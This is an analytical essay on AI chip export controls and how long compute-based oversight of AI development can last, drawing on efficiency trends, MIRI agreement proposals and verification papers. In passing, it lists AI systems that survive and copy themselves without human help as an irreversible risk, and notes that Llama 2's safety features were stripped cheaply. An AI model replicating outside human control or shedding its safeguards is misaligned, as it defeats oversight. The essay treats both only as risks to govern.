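Many people took DeepSeek's success in early 2025 as proof that the controls had failed. The company reported that the final training run for V3, the base model behind R1, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost $5.6 million. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek's low training cost showed that a skilled team could get close to the frontier with a small final run. It also showed that hardware restrictions can be too narrow. Nvidia had made the H800 for China by slowing the links between H100-class chips without reducing their arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that sent less data over those links. The US had banned exports of the chip to China by then, but DeepSeek already had its supply.

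V3 was therefore trained on chips with the full arithmetic speed of an H100, not on H20s, and a new company could not have bought those chips under later American limits. DeepSeek's paper made clear that the $5.6 million left out earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. R1 came after OpenAI had shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length would work. Matching that result was remarkable, but it is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek could have got there first.

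Almost two years later, the pattern DeepSeek set has lasted. Despite the controls, Chinese developers match American models within months and at lower cost. Efficiency gains have not kept them from falling behind again when the next American models come out.

### Where a shortage of compute still hurts

Critics of the controls argue that efficiency, distillation and Chinese chips will make them pointless. Barnett's finding that half of a set of published innovations needed very little compute supports the efficiency argument. Distillation is harder to answer, because chip limits don't stop a company from collecting a rival's outputs over the internet. Chip controls and limits on model access therefore have to work together. If American companies keep selling access to their best models, some of the advantage from restricting hardware is lost.

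Chinese chips pose the largest long-term risk to export controls. Every chip that Nvidia cannot sell creates demand for Huawei, and James argues that Chinese chips had already won much of the domestic market by the time the first H200s arrived. Beijing's refusal to let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggests that it would protect its own industry even if Washington lifted every restriction. That weakens the argument that selling more American chips would keep China dependent on them. But Horinger's 7% figure shows that Chinese production was still far behind in 2026, and the MATCH Act's limits on manufacturing equipment are meant to keep it there. Those limits also hurt allies economically, as ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year.

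Supporters of the controls say that a follower can copy results but not compute, and their case is strongest for research. In Greenblatt's formula, which gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, a company with the same researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute improves its algorithms about a third as fast. The gap is wider if AI agents do most of the research, because they run on the same scarce chips. A company with a tenth of the compute then has a tenth of both the research labor and the compute for experiments, and improves its algorithms about a tenth as fast. The company can hide this weakness as long as it can learn from the leaders. If they stop publishing and keep their strongest models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the follower has to rely on its own experiments.

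A run that Colossus 2 could finish in 100 days would take about 40 years on 10,000 H200s. A smaller developer can reach the resulting model's capabilities later, once better methods have reduced the compute needed, but it cannot be the first to find out what a run of that size produces.

A model's owner still needs compute to run it. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country is more powerful, whether the copies write software, search for security flaws or do research. This may become the strongest argument for controls as agents take on more work, since demand for inference has grown much faster than the supply of chips. But the argument depends on the controls restricting inference as well as training. SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push Chinese developers to train at home and run their models overseas, and anybody with enough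 chips can host a Chinese open-weight model. Memory speed matters more than TPP for inference, so a limit set mainly by TPP restricts inference least.

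## How long can compute-based oversight last?

Compute-based oversight means any rule or monitoring that finds or limits AI development through the chips it needs. It can probably cover the newest models for as long as they need enormous data centres, but it covers any particular capability for a much shorter time. If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a capability threefold a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take a single chip in about eight years. Control over who can run such a model may end sooner, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

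### The conditions for governing through compute

Sastry and colleagues give three conditions under which governing AI through compute works well: a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Better algorithms and data erode these conditions by reducing the compute that a capability takes. Better chips lower the cost of each operation and fit the same work into a smaller building. Rising chip rents in 2026 made compute more expensive again for developers that do not own chips, but did not make small clusters easier to detect. Advances in distributed training, which splits one run between several sites, would also weaken the link between large runs and large data centres.

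Bigger budgets make oversight easier, but only at the frontier. The number of chips in the largest training runs has grown about 1.7-fold a year since 2018, so the newest models are trained at ever larger sites that are easier to spot. But a leader's spending does not raise the number of chips a latecomer needs to match an older model.

### From 10,000 chips to one

Suppose that a capability takes 10,000 chips today. The chips in the largest training runs have become about 1.41 times as fast each year. If algorithmic efficiency also grows by a factor a each year, and the run always takes the same time, then after t years:

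chips needed = 10,000 / (1.41 × a)^t

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Chips after 1 year | Chips after 3 years | Chips after 5 years | One chip is enough after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4,400 | 870 | 170 | 11 years |
| 3× | 2,400 | 130 | 7 | 6 years |
| 10× | 710 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 years |

As a rough check, the device-hours needed to match GPT-2 fell 224-fold in seven years, or about 2.2-fold a year, which is close to the rate in the slowest row. But GPT-2 is a small model, and nobody needed distillation to match it.

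Most of the factors the formula ignores would lengthen these times. For example, a model has to fit in memory. Even compressed, Kimi K2.6 needs the memory of at least seven H100s, so a latecomer with one chip would have to get the same capability from a much smaller model, which may not be possible for every capability.

Some efficiency gains also appear only in large runs, as the experiments with Transformers suggested. But one H100 running for 100 days performs roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to get much of that benefit, so this effect would slow the decline but not stop it. Researchers may also run out of good ideas. The trends behind the table cover only a few years, so an eleven-year forecast extends far beyond the data.

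A developer willing to train for a year instead of 100 days needs less than a third as many chips. With threefold efficiency gains, this brings forward the date when a single chip is enough by almost a year.

### A regime that could expire

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who also compiled the list of 36 innovations, examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided to. He assumes the regime in a draft agreement that he published with Scher, Abecassis and others in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to postpone, possibly for decades, AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task.

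The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, and officials would track new chips from the factory. It would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. People could keep using existing models.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the banned amount, and renting enough compute for 10²⁴ FLOP cost only about $1.9 million in October 2026. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

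Even so, the limits depend on slow algorithmic progress. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s pass the 10²² FLOP threshold in under three weeks and perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, a fifth of the banned amount. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after about 18 months a year-long run on that unmonitored cluster would achieve as much as a run of the banned size does today. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, this would take a little over eight months. The draft relies on its research restrictions to prevent this.

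*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to undo. Barnett judges five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new methods that need much less training compute, or that gain capability from more compute at inference
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
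- the release of AI systems that can survive and copy themselves without human help

He rates six others difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips and a society that has come to depend on AI. He considers the remaining four reversible, and these are mostly political, such as AI companies' influence or states' refusal to accept inspections. The ratings are his own judgement, but the pattern is sensible, because a government can change its policy or buy back chips but nobody can make a published method secret again.

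The pathways also make each other worse. A thousand smuggled chips matter more if better algorithms let them train a stronger model, and algorithms would improve faster if governments failed to restrict research. Barnett knows of no reliable sign that would warn governments before it was too late, so he recommends acting early. Governments could require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that would probably reject inspections. They could also fund monitoring technology and make developers report their models' capabilities. He thinks these steps would cost little compared with a halt.

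### Why running a model is harder to restrict than training it

Barnett would focus on training because a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Once a dangerous model exists, officials must also watch every cluster that could run it. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would be too loose for that, since 16 of them can hold two copies of Kimi K2.6 in memory.

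Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, and developers save many versions during training. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government.

Barnett's regime lets people keep using today's models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. That assumption is questionable because his definition includes systems that can substantially help to develop more dangerous ones, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that some current models already speed up AI research. If those models meet the definition, restricting training is no longer enough on its own, though Anthropic can still limit access to models whose weights it has not published.

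### Monitoring has to widen

Two years before *The Closing Window* described the draft regime's weaknesses, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reached a similar conclusion about how one country can check that another is keeping its promises. It calculates that if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who want to catch every run that reaches a fixed capability must therefore watch smaller clusters each year.

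Small clusters are also hard to spot. The paper estimates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and that around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, a capability that takes 12 megawatts today will take about 110 kilowatts in three years, as much as 100 homes use. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the fewer than 20 factories that can make them instead of searching for data centres. This works better for new chips than for those already sold.

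Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Under one proposal, compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors rerun samples of it on machines that both sides trust, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s performs about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP its owner would have to account for more than 99.7% of the work. If the limit were cut to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, the unexplained share would have to fall at the same rate, to about 0.1% after one year.

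Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send answers to users but too little for a large training run. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment. Adding secure monitoring hardware to existing chips would take one to three years, and building it into new ones would take two to five. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 after two years and 40 after five, so monitoring designed for today's clusters could be obsolete by the time it is ready.

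Both papers expect the same trend, but *Mechanisms* is more hopeful, because inspectors with physical access can substitute for technology that does not exist yet if governments want an agreement badly enough. *The Closing Window* gives more weight to the possibility that governments will want one too late.

A regime could at least keep its limits up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing this with a broad set of capability tests. Regulators would lower the limit on training FLOP whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than its predecessors. But the lower limit would help only where officials could monitor the chips.

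### The newest models are easier to see

The shrinking size of the cluster needed for a given capability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop that capability from spreading, but less so for a government that mainly wants to know what the leading developers are building. Sastry and colleagues point out that training a frontier model takes more compute each year, even as matching older capabilities takes less. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the newest ones will come from a small number of data centres.

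The trend implies a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. Even spread over 100 days, that run would take about 9% of the AI compute in operation a year earlier. Hardly anyone could assemble that many chips without suppliers, power companies and satellite analysts noticing.

Monitoring only the best-known laboratories would still miss a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller AI companies and uses such as video recommendation. Most of it was in clusters too small to train a frontier model, but much of it could train models that were at the frontier a few years ago.

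The next table shows how long it would be before two smaller clusters could reproduce a capability that first appears in a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming their hardware does not improve.

| Cluster | 1.6× efficiency gains | 3× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s for 100 days | 11 years | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| 16 H100s for a year | 22 years | 9 years | 4.4 years |

Even if the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, the highest of the main estimates, it would take two and a half years before the smaller cluster could train a model with the same capability. On these figures, oversight of training gives governments years of warning before a new capability can be trained undetected. Growing budgets lengthen that warning, though spending growth will probably slow from about 2028.

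Downloading a model takes much less time than training one. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so even if officials monitor training well, they get only a few months of useful warning about capabilities that developers publish. The warning could last years only if developers kept dangerous weights private and nobody stole them.

Oversight of large runs also misses dangerous models that were never expensive to train, such as specialised biological ones.

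### Using the warning time

Sastry and colleagues expect better hardware and software to make many risky capabilities achievable with compute that nobody can govern. They argue that society should use the powerful compute it can still govern to build defences before that happens. For example, developers could use the strongest models to find and repair flaws in widely used software while few attackers have comparable models.

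Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far. Defenders benefited from the five months that passed before GLM-5.3 showed similar skills. But patches take longer to reach users than to write, as the attacks built from Firefox patches showed.

Defenses against older AI capabilities have to work even when everyone has those capabilities, because a government cannot watch every computer. Safeguards inside a model are not enough once its weights are public, because people can remove them. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat for less than $200 with one chip. Fixing software vulnerabilities and controlling the physical materials an attacker needs do not depend on the attacker's model refusing to help.

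Scher and colleagues reply that defence will not always work, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have better tools for a dangerous period. The disagreement is about whether some capability would be both catastrophic in the hands of a few people and impossible to defend against. A delay of several years may be enough if no such capability exists, but if one does, the delay only postpones the disaster unless governments use it to find a lasting safeguard.

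There is also a reason not to keep extending oversight to smaller machines. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules for those chips leave almost all computing unaffected. If dangerous models could run or train on ordinary computers, applying the same rules to them would require surveillance of ordinary people, which Scher and colleagues also think would be wrong.

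### Restricting research to keep compute scarce

Governments could try to slow the fall in compute requirements by restricting research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for doing so. Steady threefold gains would mean that smaller clusters need monitoring each year. A single invention can bring several years' progress at once, with little warning. And a new approach to AI might need so little compute that chip controls would no longer work.

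Research restrictions could make compute-based oversight last much longer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. In Greenblatt's formula, cutting research labour and research compute to a tenth makes progress a tenth as fast, so a threefold yearly gain becomes 1.12-fold. It would then take almost 60 years, instead of six, for a capability that needs 10,000 H100s to fit on 16. If the restrictions only halved the effort, it would take 12 years. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and Greenblatt's formula was not meant for a case where the remaining researchers work in secret.

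Secret research would be hard to find. About half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster that small. But using the results in a large model takes far more chips, so inspectors could review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A group that had secretly found a better algorithm would reveal it by using it on those clusters, though the group could still use the algorithm in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem for any agreement.

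Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most useful against hidden projects, and automated review of code and AI use to work best at known companies. The American financial regulator's whistleblower scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, shows how a reward could work. Officials would also have a fairly small group to watch, since Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI.

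The restrictions have serious drawbacks. Scher warns that governments could use the same tools to suppress dissent or legitimate research, and badly drawn rules could stop harmless work. The restrictions would also delay AI's benefits. Barnett accepts that delay in return for safer development, but someone who thinks current models are low-risk, or hopes for medical advances from the next ones, could reasonably disagree.

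American law adds another obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The best precedent for classification is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons research secret by default. Mark and Scher think a rule requiring approval before a company releases a model would be easier to defend, partly because the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Secrecy can also fail in practice. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

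Researchers at the same institute have differed on whether the restrictions are necessary. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and David Abecassis, suggests banning specific lines of algorithmic research and monitoring researchers' computers, but says governments might delay dangerous AI by decades without such measures. A year later, *The Closing Window* concluded that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

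The later view fits the evidence better if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, since even 1.6-fold gains would undermine a compute limit within a few years. A government that only wants to examine the newest models before release does not need research restrictions, and their burden would be hard to justify.

Progress in AI agents, rather than government decisions, may determine how long compute-based oversight can last. While people do most AI research, a secret project has to recruit rare experts, and others might notice when those experts disappear from public work. Once agents can do the research, the project needs only chips and a capable model. Inspectors would then have to watch how people use AI on clusters of every size, including those with 16 chips or fewer, which the draft agreement exempts.
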